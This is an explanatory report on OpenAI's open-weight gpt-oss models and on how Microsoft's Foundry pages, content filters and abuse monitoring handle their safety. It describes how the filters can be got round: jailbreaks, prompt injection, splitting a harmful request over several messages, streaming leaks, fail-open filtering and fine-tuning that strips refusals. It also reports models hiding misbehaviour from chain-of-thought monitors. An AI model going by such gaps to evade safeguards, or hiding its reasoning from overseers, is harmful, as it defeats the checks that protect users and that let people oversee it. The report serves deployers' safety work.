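# Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry Pages and Default Safeguards for OpenAI's gpt-oss Models

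## What did OpenAI release, and which safeguards did it leave to others?

gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b are two language models that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released on 5 August 2025. They are open-weight models, which means that anyone may download the trained parameters (the weights), run them and modify them. OpenAI had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The same day, Microsoft made both models available in Azure AI Foundry, its cloud platform for finding, deploying and managing AI models, which now goes by the name Microsoft Foundry.

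OpenAI released the weights with a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, safety tests and limits. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that some deployers will have to add safeguards that OpenAI's own products already have. A customer who finds gpt-oss in Microsoft's catalog may never open the model card, so whether they have those safeguards depends a good deal on what Microsoft tells them and which protections it turns on by default.

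### The models and their terms of use

Both models read and write only text. They are reasoning models, which means they write out a chain of thought before answering. This working text can run to thousands of words on a hard problem. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion at any one step. The smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion and uses 3.6 billion. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights, so the larger model fits on a single data-center graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller runs on systems with as little as 16 GB, such as a well-equipped PC. OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), reports that the larger model performed close to o4-mini, one of the company's commercial reasoning models at the time, on core reasoning benchmarks.

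OpenAI released the models under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license that permits modification, redistribution and commercial use, and attached a two-sentence usage policy. In the first sentence of the *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI says it hopes people will use the tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically". The second requires only that users comply with applicable law. *Update the model name in USAGE_POLICY*, a change record by dkundel-openai and Enes, shows that the gpt-oss-120b version differs only in the model's name.

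The rules for OpenAI's hosted services are much longer. In a copy saved in October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* prohibit impersonation, academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automated high-stakes decisions in areas such as housing, employment or credit without human review. A company could use gpt-oss to reject job applicants without human review and still comply with the gpt-oss policy, provided the law allowed it, but using OpenAI's hosted models for the same purpose would violate the *Usage policies*.

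### Safeguards inside and outside the weights

OpenAI writes in the model card that open models "present a different risk profile than proprietary models". A company that hosts its own model can monitor how people use it, tighten filters or close accounts. Once the weights are public, determined attackers can retrain the model to stop refusing requests or to get better at causing harm, and OpenAI can't monitor use, add protections or revoke access.

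OpenAI explains on a help page (copy of August 2026) that it does not serve gpt-oss in ChatGPT or through its API, the interface developers use to call its hosted models. It does not receive the data that people send to self-hosted copies, and it gives no technical support for them. It provides a form for reporting content that violates its policies, though it could probably do little about a copy running on someone else's server.

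OpenAI trained model-level safeguards into the gpt-oss weights, so every copy includes them. It filtered harmful material, especially on hazardous biology, out of the training text. It then applied deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers, so that the model refuses requests for illicit advice and resists jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around its refusals). System-level safeguards are the software and staff around a model, including classifiers that check prompts and answers, monitoring for patterns of misuse, and procedures for suspending customers. The download includes none of these, so whoever runs the service has to supply them.

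If someone asks a hosted chatbot for help with a violent crime, the model will probably refuse. If a prompt gets past the refusal, an output filter may still block the answer, and monitoring may flag the account after several attempts. On a self-hosted copy with no added safeguards, the refusal is the only barrier, and anyone who has the weights can remove it with further training.

For Microsoft's customers, the most important sentence in the card is OpenAI's statement that, in some contexts, developers and enterprises "will need to implement extra safeguards" to replicate the system-level protections of its API and products. OpenAI does not specify the contexts, and it does not list the protections anywhere in the card, so a deployer who wants to match them must first work out what they are. OpenAI has since published a partial aid, gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that classify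 text against a policy the deployer writes. On its help page, OpenAI recommends them for filtering inputs and outputs, among other uses, but the deployer still has to install and run them.

OpenAI called the document a "model card" rather than a "system card" because many different parties will build gpt-oss into many different systems and make their own decisions about how to keep those systems safe. The card's default test results therefore describe the model as released and are not evidence about any product built on it, including Microsoft's.

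OpenAI also advises developers to filter, moderate or summarize the models' chain of thought before showing it to users. This text can contain invented claims and language that falls outside OpenAI's safety policies, because the company deliberately put no direct training pressure on it. OpenAI did this to keep the chain of thought worth monitoring, since its earlier research had found that models under pressure to avoid "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway.

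In a harmless demonstration in the launch post, the instructions forbid gpt-oss-120b to say "5" in any form. OpenAI reports that when a user asks the model to count to five, its answer stops at "about 4.9", but its chain of thought repeatedly includes the forbidden number. If the model were withholding a confidential instruction instead of a number, an application that displayed the chain of thought would leak that instruction.

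### Results of OpenAI's safety tests

For the card, OpenAI compared both models with o4-mini. In the tests of disallowed content and jailbreaks, other language models graded the answers, and the score is the share they did not find unsafe under OpenAI's policies. In the remaining tests, a high score means the model followed the higher-ranked instructions. For tests with several categories, the table gives the lowest and highest category scores.

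| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, standard set (8 categories) | 0.967–1.000 | 0.947–1.000 | 0.955–1.000 |
| Disallowed content, Production Benchmarks (11 categories) | 0.692–0.967 | 0.656–0.951 | 0.658–0.932 |
| Known jailbreaks (4 categories) | 0.979–0.993 | 0.960–0.982 | 0.974–0.991 |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 0.832 | 0.881 | 0.993 |
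| Resisting prompt injection | 0.780 | 0.639 | 0.917 |
| Withholding a phrase, system message | 0.912 | 0.793 | 0.937 |
| Withholding a phrase, developer message | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.912 |
| Protecting a password, system message | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.982 |
| Protecting a password, developer message | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.947 |

The standard set has become too easy to be informative, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it. Its successor, Production Benchmarks, uses longer conversations that look more like real use. On this set, gpt-oss-120b beat o4-mini in nine of eleven categories, tied in one and fell behind on violent illicit requests (0.817 against 0.845), where the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored only 0.744. Both gpt-oss models scored lowest on non-violent illicit requests, where graders found roughly three in ten of the larger model's answers unsafe. OpenAI made this set hard on purpose, so that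 figure is not a failure rate for ordinary traffic, but output filters are meant to catch the unsafe answers that a model's own training doesn't prevent.

OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongReject, which inserts a known jailbreak into prompts from the refusal tests. All three models resisted the jailbreaks about equally well. The test covered only known techniques and unmodified weights, and a deployer cannot assume that attackers will use only known techniques or that the weights will be unmodified.

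The models' weak spot is the instruction hierarchy OpenAI trained them to follow, which puts the system message first, then the developer's message, then the user's. It is meant to let a company that hosts the model, or a developer who builds on it, set rules that users cannot easily override. OpenAI tested it with user messages designed to extract the system prompt or to make the model say "access granted" after it had been told not to. Both gpt-oss models did clearly worse than o4-mini on these two tests, and gpt-oss-20b failed to resist prompt injection in more than a third of cases.

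A system message containing rules is the easiest safeguard for a deployer to add, but OpenAI acknowledges that it may do less to prevent jailbreaks in gpt-oss than in o4-mini. As OpenAI points out, developers can fine-tune the models (train them further) to resist the jailbreaks they encounter, but this takes a small company far more work than writing a prompt.

The models also have limited factual reliability. Without web access, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, compared with 91% for gpt-oss-20b and 75% for o4-mini.

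In its launch post, OpenAI said the models offered "the same safety standards as our recent proprietary models". The results support this for refusals and known jailbreaks, but not for the instruction hierarchy. The comparison also leaves out the system-level protections that OpenAI put around o4-mini when it served that model to customers.

### The tests for severe harm

OpenAI also checked whether gpt-oss-120b could contribute to catastrophes. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy for dangerous capabilities, tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The relevant threshold is "High", which the framework defines as capabilities that significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help toward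 creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The released version of gpt-oss-120b stayed below OpenAI's indicative thresholds in all three areas.

Attackers can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version is not enough. To simulate such an attack, OpenAI made internal versions of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refused requests and trained them further to make them more capable in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even these versions did not reach the High capability level. Outside experts (METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang) reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, 11 of which OpenAI acted on.

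OpenAI also concluded that the release would not advance what open models can do in biology, because on most of the tests at least one existing open model scored nearly as well. Wallace and colleagues, though, allow that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability.

This is better evidence than the refusal rates that developers of open models had usually reported, but it has limits. OpenAI ran the tests and made the final judgment itself, it put only the larger model through the adversarial training, and it notes that better techniques could draw more capability out of a model than its cybersecurity tests did. For a business choosing safeguards, the bigger limit is that the finding on High capability doesn't cover everyday harms. A model far below High can still write a scam email, a harassing message or bad advice to someone in crisis, and a deployer needs filters and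 monitoring for those harms.

### Microsoft Foundry and the routes to gpt-oss

Microsoft describes Foundry (copy of June 2026) as a platform within Azure, its cloud service, for running enterprise AI and developing applications. The name has changed often. According to DeMichillie (2026), in *Foundry Gets New Name, Anthropic Models*, the product began as Azure AI Studio in November 2023, became Azure AI Foundry a year later and Microsoft Foundry in November 2025. Its catalog offers models by several routes, which differ in who runs the model:

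- Sold by Azure: Microsoft hosts the model and sells access under its own terms. In a May 2026 copy of its documentation, Microsoft lists gpt-oss-120b for this kind of deployment, still as a preview.
- Hosted by a partner: an outside company offers its service through the catalog. Microsoft's *Foundry Models* page names Fireworks AI among the providers.
- Managed compute: the customer rents dedicated capacity for the weights. In the older "classic" Foundry (copy of April 2026), Microsoft describes this as deployment on dedicated virtual machines. In the new Foundry (copy of June 2026), Microsoft uses the same name for a preview service in which it runs the hardware and the customer has no virtual machines to look after. The May 2026 documentation lists both gpt-oss models under managed compute.
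- On a device: Foundry Local, Microsoft's software for running models on a user's own machine, has offered gpt-oss-20b for Windows since launch day.

Customers can also bypass Foundry, download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and run them wherever they like.

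## What do Microsoft's pages tell customers about the models' safety?

The catalog pages for gpt-oss contain very little about safety. The page for the version that Microsoft itself hosts and sells doesn't link to OpenAI's model card. Microsoft's general documentation has more safety information, but customers have to look for it, and its model-specific advice is mostly about other models.

### The catalog listings

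A model can have several catalog pages because each page describes one listing. Microsoft has at least two pages for the larger model. *gpt-oss-120B* covers the model sold by Azure, and *OpenAI gpt-oss-120b* covers a copy that Fireworks AI runs. Microsoft has at least four pages for the smaller model. *gpt-oss-20b* lists OpenAI as the publisher, *openai-gpt-oss-20b* covers the version from Hugging Face, *FW-GPT-OSS-20B* covers the Fireworks version, and *gpt-oss-20b-generic-cpu* covers a version converted to run on a PC's ordinary processor.

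The table shows what a stored copy of each page contains. A "chain-of-thought note" is a remark that the model's reasoning text is not intended for end users.

| Listing | Publisher or provider | Version | Date of copy | Safety statement | Link to OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B (sold by Azure) | OpenAI | 4 | 22 October 2026 | Chain-of-thought note only | None |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 9 | 4 June 2026 | Chain-of-thought note only | Yes, without a summary |
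| openai-gpt-oss-20b | Hugging Face | 1 | 2 May 2026 | Chain-of-thought note only | Yes, labeled "System card" |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Fireworks | 1 | 2 June 2026 | "See Responsible AI", with no such text on the copy | None |
| FW-GPT-OSS-20B | Fireworks | 1 | 24 July 2026 | Chain-of-thought note only | None |
| gpt-oss-20b-generic-cpu | Microsoft | 1 | 24 November 2026 | Any risk is the user's responsibility | None, but refers to the gpt-oss-20b page |

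Microsoft's page for the model it sells begins with the commercial advantages: one license, unified billing, support, and infrastructure that is "secure and managed by Microsoft". That security applies to the hosting and doesn't affect what the model will write. The "About this model" section contains only one line: "The provider has not supplied this information." OpenAI, the model's publisher, had put its model card online fourteen months earlier.

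That line is a default in Microsoft's template. It appears dozens of times in *OpenAI Fields*, a reference page for the application-building toolkit Aspire that reproduces catalog descriptions. The entries for GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 have it too, so Microsoft did not single out gpt-oss. But a customer who takes the line literally will conclude that OpenAI had nothing to say.

The gpt-oss-20b page is better. It has one sentence referring readers to OpenAI's "gpt-oss-120b model card". The card covers both models, but someone who has chosen the smaller one could easily think it is the wrong document. The Hugging Face listing also links to the card, labeled "System card", a term OpenAI deliberately avoided for gpt-oss.

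The longest warnings on the Fireworks pages are about data. Microsoft calls Fireworks on Foundry a "Non-Microsoft Product" and tells customers that their data will leave Microsoft's systems, that its documentation on where data stays does not apply, and that they must judge for themselves whether this meets their compliance requirements. Microsoft also cites "the official model card" there, but only for the amount of memory the model needs.

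The CPU version has the bluntest statement, in which Microsoft says that the model is only an optimization of the original, that "any risk associated with the model is the responsibility of the user", and that users should verify and test it for their own scenarios. A copy of Microsoft's *gpt-oss-20b-cuda-gpu* from August 2025, for PCs with NVIDIA graphics processors, has the same disclaimer. So do the conversions of DeepSeek, Mistral and Qwen models in Aspire's *Local Fields*, and even those of Phi, Microsoft's own model family. The disclaimer is therefore boilerplate, not a judgment about gpt-oss. It assigns responsibility to users without describing the risks or what users could do about them. To find that information, a user would have to follow the reference to the gpt-oss-20b page and from there the link to OpenAI's card.

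### OpenAI's safety notes, one by one

None of the six pages includes the warning that some deployers "will need to implement extra safeguards", but readers of the gpt-oss-20b and Hugging Face pages can reach it through the link.

Microsoft's pages also omit OpenAI's explanation that open weights carry a different risk because attackers can retrain the models. Microsoft presents retraining purely as a benefit, with "Fine-tunable" as one of six selling points on the 120b page.

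Microsoft's catalog pages also leave out OpenAI's usage policy and name at most the license. On the gpt-oss-20b page, Microsoft praises the Apache 2.0 terms in the description but lists the license as "Custom" in the specifications. Leaving out the usage policy matters little in practice, since it requires only that users obey the law. Customers must also follow Microsoft's own Acceptable Use Policy and its code of conduct for AI services when using Foundry.

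Microsoft could have set stricter terms for gpt-oss, as it has for some other models. A June 2026 copy of its model-specific terms sets extra conditions for Grok, Llama, Mistral and Black Forest Labs models, but none for gpt-oss. Customers who use models from Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, must filter for unlawful content or review outputs before distributing them, and must take reasonable steps to monitor their own users for abuse. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's model card only recommends comparable measures.

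None of the pages includes OpenAI's test results. They omit gpt-oss-20b's poor resistance to prompt injection, which matters to developers who plan to control the model with a system message. They also omit reassuring results, including those on biological and cyber risk. Microsoft would probably have included these if it had been selecting information to make the models look safe. More likely, it copied an existing list of features and added little.

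That would also explain why the list includes one piece of safety advice. It describes "Full chain-of-thought" as an aid to debugging and adds that it's "not intended to be shown to end users." This is, if anything, stricter than OpenAI's advice, which allows developers to show a filtered or summarized version. But the list gives no reason for the advice, which comes at the end of a bullet point about a feature. The same bullet point promises "increased trust in outputs", although OpenAI warns that the reasoning text can contain invented claims. On the Fireworks page for gpt-oss-120b, Microsoft mentions chain of thought as a strength but omits the advice.

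### Could the copies be missing something?

The catalog pages could contain more text than the stored copies show. Microsoft describes a catalog page in the classic version of Foundry as having separate tabs for details, benchmarks, deployments and license (copy of April 2026), and a stored copy may hold only one tab. The "See Responsible AI" pointer on the Fireworks page suggests that a further text exists or was meant to exist.

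Stored copies of other catalog pages do contain such text. Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* page, for a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a section headed "Responsible AI considerations", with entries on safety techniques and safety evaluations. On the page for an earlier version, *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, Microsoft reports that its evaluation found the model "less safe than other models evaluated and offered through Azure Direct". In *DeepSeek R1 0528*, Microsoft says that it and outside researchers found DeepSeek R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China, "less aligned than other models", with a higher risk of harmful content and lower scores on jailbreak tests. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Microsoft recommends that customers use Azure AI Content Safety, its service for detecting harmful content, and test their own production systems. It also warns that the model's reasoning output may be more harmful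 than its answers.

Microsoft's template has room for safety notes, which Microsoft has included for an open-weight model, and copies of its pages can capture them. The gpt-oss pages probably have no such notes, possibly because Microsoft writes them mainly when its evaluation finds a problem and gpt-oss-120b did well enough not to need one. But the notes can also include good results. Aspire's copy of the catalog description for gpt-4o-realtime-preview, an OpenAI voice model, reports that the model scored no higher than "Medium" in tests for dangerous capabilities and that more than 70 outside experts had probed it for weaknesses. Without notes on the gpt-oss-120b page, a customer can't tell whether Microsoft found no problems or just didn't report its results.

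### The launch post

In its August 2025 blog post announcing the models, Microsoft writes mostly about control. It says customers can run OpenAI models "entirely on their own terms", add proprietary data and produce new versions "in hours—not weeks". They can also retrain individual layers or compress the models to fit on a laptop. Microsoft tells business leaders that the models offer performance "with no black boxes".

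Microsoft's post has only one general sentence about safety, near the end. It says that "Foundry's built-in safety and security tools ensure consistent governance, compliance, and trust", whether the model is open or proprietary. Microsoft does not name the tools or mention that OpenAI had asked some deployers to add safeguards. The resources listed at the end cover deployment and pricing. "Consistent" is also a strong word, since Microsoft's own documentation shows that some routes on the platform come with a content filter and others leave it to the customer to connect one.

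The post also promises developers that open weights let them build with confidence, "understanding exactly how your model works". Developers who have the weights can inspect and modify a model, but they need to test it to find out how it will respond to a hostile prompt, because nobody can tell that from reading billions of parameters.

Microsoft had been more specific about an earlier open-weight model. In *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft reported red teaming (simulated attacks on the model), automated assessments of the model's behavior and security reviews, and said that content filtering was on by default, though customers could opt out. Customers may have needed more reassurance about R1, given what Microsoft found when testing it. Microsoft also had less reason to describe any testing of gpt-oss because OpenAI had published its test results on launch day,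 though Microsoft could easily have linked to them.

### The transparency note

Microsoft publishes transparency notes to explain how its AI services work, what their limitations are and what customers can do about them. Microsoft mentions gpt-oss-120b once in an April 2026 copy of the note for Azure OpenAI, the service through which it offers OpenAI's models. The mention is in a table of models, where a check mark shows that gpt-oss-120b handles text and code.

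Much of the general advice still applies. Microsoft warns against open-ended content generation, uses that could cause serious injury, and decisions that affect people's access to credit, jobs or housing, and it recommends human review where the stakes are high. This advice goes well beyond OpenAI's usage policy for gpt-oss, but it is about language models in general and doesn't cover how gpt-oss differs from the others.

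For details on reasoning models, Microsoft refers readers to OpenAI's system cards for o1, o3-mini, o3 and o4-mini, Deep Research and GPT-5, but not to the gpt-oss card. Listing only these cards could do more harm than listing none, because they describe models that OpenAI served with its own protections. A customer who used the o4-mini card as a guide to gpt-oss-120b would get a fair idea of its refusals but greatly overestimate how well it follows a developer's rules when they conflict with a user's instructions.

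In the note, Microsoft also lists risks of fine-tuning: poor data, loss of general ability, models that repeat their training data, and reasoning that becomes harder to explain. It does not list OpenAI's main worry about gpt-oss, that someone will use fine-tuning to remove the refusals. Microsoft says it checks the training data and outputs of "advanced fine-tuned models" for harmful content, but it can only do so for models trained on its own service.

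Microsoft does give a specific warning about GPT-5.4 in this document. It says the model has "an elevated risk" of producing explicit content, and harmful content in summaries, compared with earlier versions, and recommends that customers check their filter settings before launch.

### Which versions Microsoft has evaluated

The clearest statement is in a different transparency note, on Foundry's safety-testing tools. In a copy from April 2026, Microsoft says it has evaluated the models sold directly by Azure against its Responsible AI standards. All other models, including those from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

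Microsoft has evaluated gpt-oss-120b as a model it sells, but not the Fireworks version of the same model in the same catalog. It also hasn't evaluated the Hugging Face and Fireworks listings of gpt-oss-20b. The remaining gpt-oss-20b page lists OpenAI as the publisher and has no "Direct from Azure" label, so that version is presumably unevaluated too, although Microsoft doesn't mention it by name. Both models' main pages list OpenAI as the publisher, so a customer has no obvious way to know that Microsoft has tested gpt-oss-120b but probably not gpt-oss-20b.

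Customers can learn from the pages that Microsoft evaluated gpt-oss-120b, but not which tests the company ran or how the model performed. In its overview of the catalog, Microsoft promises that documentation for models sold by Azure will provide "customer visibility to model risks, mitigations, and limitations". Neither the catalog page nor the Azure OpenAI transparency note does this for gpt-oss-120b.

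Microsoft recommends that customers run their own safety evaluations in either case, and it sells a tool to do this. One copy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, generates hostile prompts and sends them to the customer's application, and another rates the answers. The tests cover hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, jailbreaks and copyrighted text. They don't cover non-violent illicit advice, such as help with fraud, which is the category where both gpt-oss models scored lowest in OpenAI's harder tests. Microsoft says the tool works best in English and does not replace manual testing by people who know the application.

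### Is a short page with a link enough?

There is a reasonable case for linking to OpenAI's model card instead of summarizing it. OpenAI wrote the card and can correct it, whereas a summary on another site may go out of date or get the findings wrong. Microsoft had more than 11,000 models in its catalog when gpt-oss came out, and it can't write a careful safety digest for each. It also tells customers, in the same catalog overview, that they are responsible for reading the provider's model card and adding suitable safeguards. Other companies do much the same. NVIDIA's *gpt-oss-120b* page, for example, has the same list of features, a notice that NVIDIA did not develop the model, and a link to the card. Repeating OpenAI's warning word for word might even mislead customers about the model Microsoft hosts, since Microsoft supplies some of the missing safeguards itself.

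This defense applies only to a page with a link, and the page for the model Microsoft sells has none. Microsoft's instruction to read the model card is also unclear, because its catalog overview uses "model card" for both the provider's document and Microsoft's own catalog page. A customer could read the catalog page and believe they had followed the instruction.

Lack of space is also a weak excuse, since Microsoft found room for six selling points and OpenAI's warning is one sentence long. Microsoft could avoid nearly all the problems of a long summary by stating in one sentence which safeguards come with the listing and which the customer must add, followed by the link. This would be most useful on the gpt-oss-20b page, because customers who run the smaller model on rented machines or their own PCs have the most to add. They currently have to find the warning through a link named after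 the larger model.

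## Which filters and monitoring apply when Microsoft hosts the model?

When Microsoft hosts gpt-oss-120b, it runs two safety systems alongside the model. A content filter checks prompts and outputs in real time and can block them. Abuse monitoring analyzes many requests together for signs that a customer is misusing the service.

Microsoft's general rule for its content filter covers gpt-oss-120b, although its descriptions of the filter don't name the model. Microsoft lists gpt-oss-120b among the Azure OpenAI models that it sells directly, and its *Content filtering overview* (copy of April 2026) applies the filter to every model sold this way, except for audio models such as Whisper. Microsoft comes closest to saying so directly in its transparency note for Azure OpenAI, which covers gpt-oss-120b and describes the service as combining OpenAI's models with Microsoft's own guardrails and abuse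 detection. Microsoft also lists gpt-oss-20b among the models it sells directly, but only through managed compute and Foundry Local, so the general rule alone doesn't show whether the filter runs on the smaller model.

### The default settings

Customers don't have to turn the filter on. Unless they choose something else, Microsoft assigns each model a guardrail called Microsoft.DefaultV2. For text models, Microsoft gives these defaults (copy of June 2026):

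| Risk | Applies to | Blocks at |
|---|---|---|
| Hate and fairness | Prompts and outputs | Medium severity and above |
| Sexual content | Prompts and outputs | Medium severity and above |
| Violence | Prompts and outputs | Medium severity and above |
| Self-harm | Prompts and outputs | Medium severity and above |
| Jailbreak attempts | Prompts | No severity levels |
| Protected text, such as song lyrics and articles | Outputs | No severity levels |
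| Protected code from public repositories | Outputs | No severity levels |

For the first four risks, classifiers rate each text as safe, low, medium or high. By default, the filter blocks text rated medium or high, whether a user typed it or the model wrote it. In Microsoft's examples for hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid." counts as low, so the filter allows it. "Old people should not be hired to work, especially with computers" counts as medium because it demeans a whole group, so the filter blocks it.

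The default filter allows self-harm content that Microsoft rates as low severity, which includes instructions for drastic and unhealthy weight loss. A company that runs a chatbot for teenagers would probably want a stricter setting.

The other classifiers return only a yes or no. Jailbreak detection is the most useful of them for gpt-oss, because Microsoft's definition includes prompts designed to make a model break the rules in its system message, and gpt-oss is weakest at resisting those. But Microsoft gives no detection rates alongside these defaults, so a customer can't tell how much the filter compensates for that weakness.

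The defaults do not cover indirect attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. Microsoft has a detector for these, but customers must turn it on and mark the documents in their prompts with special tags. The omission from the defaults is significant because Microsoft promotes the model for web browsing.

Microsoft trained and tested the four harm classifiers on English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and warns that accuracy may vary in other languages.

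### What happens to a single request

Suppose a shop has built a customer-service chatbot on gpt-oss-120b. With each customer message, the shop's software sends Microsoft the system message, the conversation so far and the new message. By default, the harm classifiers and the jailbreak detector check only the latest user message, according to Microsoft (copy of May 2026). Someone who spreads a harmful request over several mild messages may therefore get it past the prompt filter, although the output filter could still catch the answer.

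If the message reaches the threshold, the request fails and the shop's software receives an HTTP 400 error, the standard web code for a bad request, labeled "content_filter". The shop must then decide what to show the customer.

If the message passes, the model writes an answer and the classifiers check that too. When they block an answer, the software still receives HTTP 200, the code for success, but the "finish_reason" field contains "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". The response normally contains no text, so software that only checks for errors would show the customer an empty reply.

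Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying the text as the model produces it. In that case, Microsoft sends each segment when it is ready and stops at the first one the filter blocks. By then, the user has already seen any earlier segments.

If the filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request finish without filtering. The software receives HTTP 200 and "stop", just as it would for an answer that had passed every check. The only sign of the failure is the error message "The contents are not filtered" among the filter results. This keeps chatbots running during an outage, but a developer who never checks for the message will show users unfiltered text without knowing it. Microsoft advises developers to check for the message, and they can write code that withholds any answer containing it.

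Microsoft's overview describes filtering of prompts and completions but doesn't specify whether a completion includes the chain of thought. A developer who posts as hesamzkr found, in *@langchain/openai for AzureChatOpenAI isn't returning reasoning content or tokens*, that Azure's raw response included gpt-oss-120b's reasoning text. Given OpenAI's warning about this text, developers should treat it as unfiltered until they have tested it.

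### Who can change the filters

Any customer can change the four severity thresholds. A customer needs approval to turn guardrails partly or fully off. Microsoft (copy of June 2026) accepts applications only from customers and partners who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program.

Nobody can edit the default guardrail, but a customer can create a new one, change its settings and assign it to the model. Without approval, the loosest setting for the four harms is High, which blocks only the most severe content. At that setting, the remark about old people would get through, and so could instructions for hurting a person or an animal, which Microsoft includes in its medium level for violence. The model might still refuse to write them, but the filter would no longer block them if it didn't.

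Any customer can apparently remove jailbreak detection without approval, although the rule about turning guardrails "partially" off could be read to forbid this. Microsoft gives only the four harm controls as examples of what customers cannot delete without approval, and its filtering overview describes the jailbreak classifier as optional.

Developers can also override the deployment's guardrail for a single request by adding a line that selects a different one. If they build an agent, a system that lets the model use tools, the agent's guardrail completely replaces the model's. An administrator who checks only the model's setting may therefore be wrong about which filter is running.

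Microsoft's guardrails overview of June 2026 reverses the labels for the Low and High filter thresholds. It calls Low "Least restrictive" and High "Most restrictive", but Low blocks everything rated low, medium or high, whereas High lets low and medium content through. Microsoft repeats the mistake in its guide to severity levels, and its configuration guide tells customers to start restrictive by choosing "higher severity thresholds". An older version of the instructions, Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry* (copy of February 2025), describes the settings correctly. A school that followed the newer labels to get the strictest filter would get the weakest one available without approval.

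### Does the simple off switch apply to gpt-oss-120b?

Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* (copy of June 2026) seems to contradict the approval rule. It covers serverless deployments, in which customers use a hosted model without managing hardware. It says customers can disable filtering when they first deploy a language model, or later with a toggle, and it doesn't mention approval. It also warns that filtering is off if customers connect through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API, unless they add it themselves.

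The approval rule almost certainly governs gpt-oss-120b. Microsoft's sample command for deploying the model creates a "GlobalStandard" deployment inside a Foundry resource, not one of the separate serverless endpoints that have the toggle. Microsoft offers other Azure OpenAI models, such as GPT-5.5, under the same deployment type. It also says in its guardrails overview that only approved customers can turn off guardrails for Azure Direct Models.

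In February 2025, Microsoft stated the rule only for Azure OpenAI models. By 12 August 2025, a week after the release, Microsoft was listing gpt-oss under Azure OpenAI, so even that narrower version would have covered it. The article's title refers to "Models sold by Azure", which a customer using gpt-oss-120b could reasonably take to include that model. Microsoft could remove the remaining doubt by naming the models to which the toggle applies.

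### Abuse monitoring

A filter that blocks one prompt doesn't stop the same person from trying a hundred variations. Microsoft uses abuse monitoring to detect that kind of persistence. In a copy from July 2025, Microsoft describes four stages:

1. Classifiers look for harmful content in prompts and outputs and rate its severity.
2. Algorithms look for patterns in the customer's traffic. Frequent or severe harmful content raises the score, as do signs of intent such as repeated jailbreak attempts.
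3. Microsoft may take a sample of the flagged material for review. An AI model usually does this first. Microsoft employees may step in when the automated review isn't confident enough or isn't available.
4. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend or end access if the customer doesn't act, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring.

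The customer here is the company that pays for the service, but the person misusing it may be one of that company's users. A shop could lose its chatbot because of what its users type into it, so the shop also has a reason to monitor them.

Monitoring can affect customers who have no filter. In *AzureOpenAI Error*, a question on Microsoft's support forum, a customer with "content filtering fully turned off" reported being temporarily blocked during load testing for behavior that "may violate our content policy". This is a single report about Azure OpenAI in general, but it fits Microsoft's description of monitoring as a separate system.

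According to Microsoft (copy of May 2026), the automated review does not store prompts or outputs. For human review, Microsoft keeps prompts and outputs in a data store in the same geography as the customer's Foundry resource. Employees can open only material that the system has flagged or that belongs to a suspicious pattern, and they need a manager's approval. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees are also located there. OpenAI does not receive any of the data. With a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process prompts in any geography where it has deployed the model, but stored data stays in the customer's geography.

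Some customers can get an exemption, for example because they handle confidential records they have no right to show Microsoft's staff. They must apply and meet eligibility rules similar to those for turning off filters. If Microsoft approves, it stops storing their prompts for monitoring and stops human review, but automated review may continue. Customers can confirm the change by looking for a "ContentLogging" setting with the value "false". Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. If it later finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, it can limit access or ask the customer to accept human review again.

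### Did monitoring cover gpt-oss from the start?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Microsoft's monitoring documentation covered only Azure OpenAI. The July 2025 copy names no other group of models. Microsoft expanded its data-privacy page to cover all Azure Direct Models on 3 October 2025, according to the page's change log. By April 2026, Microsoft had reworded its monitoring documentation to cover them too, without changing the stages of monitoring it describes.

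It is therefore somewhat unclear whether monitoring covered gpt-oss-120b in August and September 2025. Most likely it did from the beginning, since Microsoft listed the model under Azure OpenAI within a week. The October entry also records a change to a document, and Microsoft may have been monitoring other models before it updated the text. But Microsoft's monitoring documentation did not mention gpt-oss, so a customer who read it in September 2025 could not have been sure. There is less doubt about the filter because Microsoft had already documented it for its wider model service in June 2025.

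Microsoft says on its data-privacy page that Azure Direct Models in preview "may employ different privacy practices", including for abuse monitoring. It still listed gpt-oss-120b as a preview in May 2026 and doesn't explain what, if anything, was different for that model. By 22 October 2026, Microsoft had marked the model as generally available, so the exception should no longer apply.

### Harms outside the filter's categories

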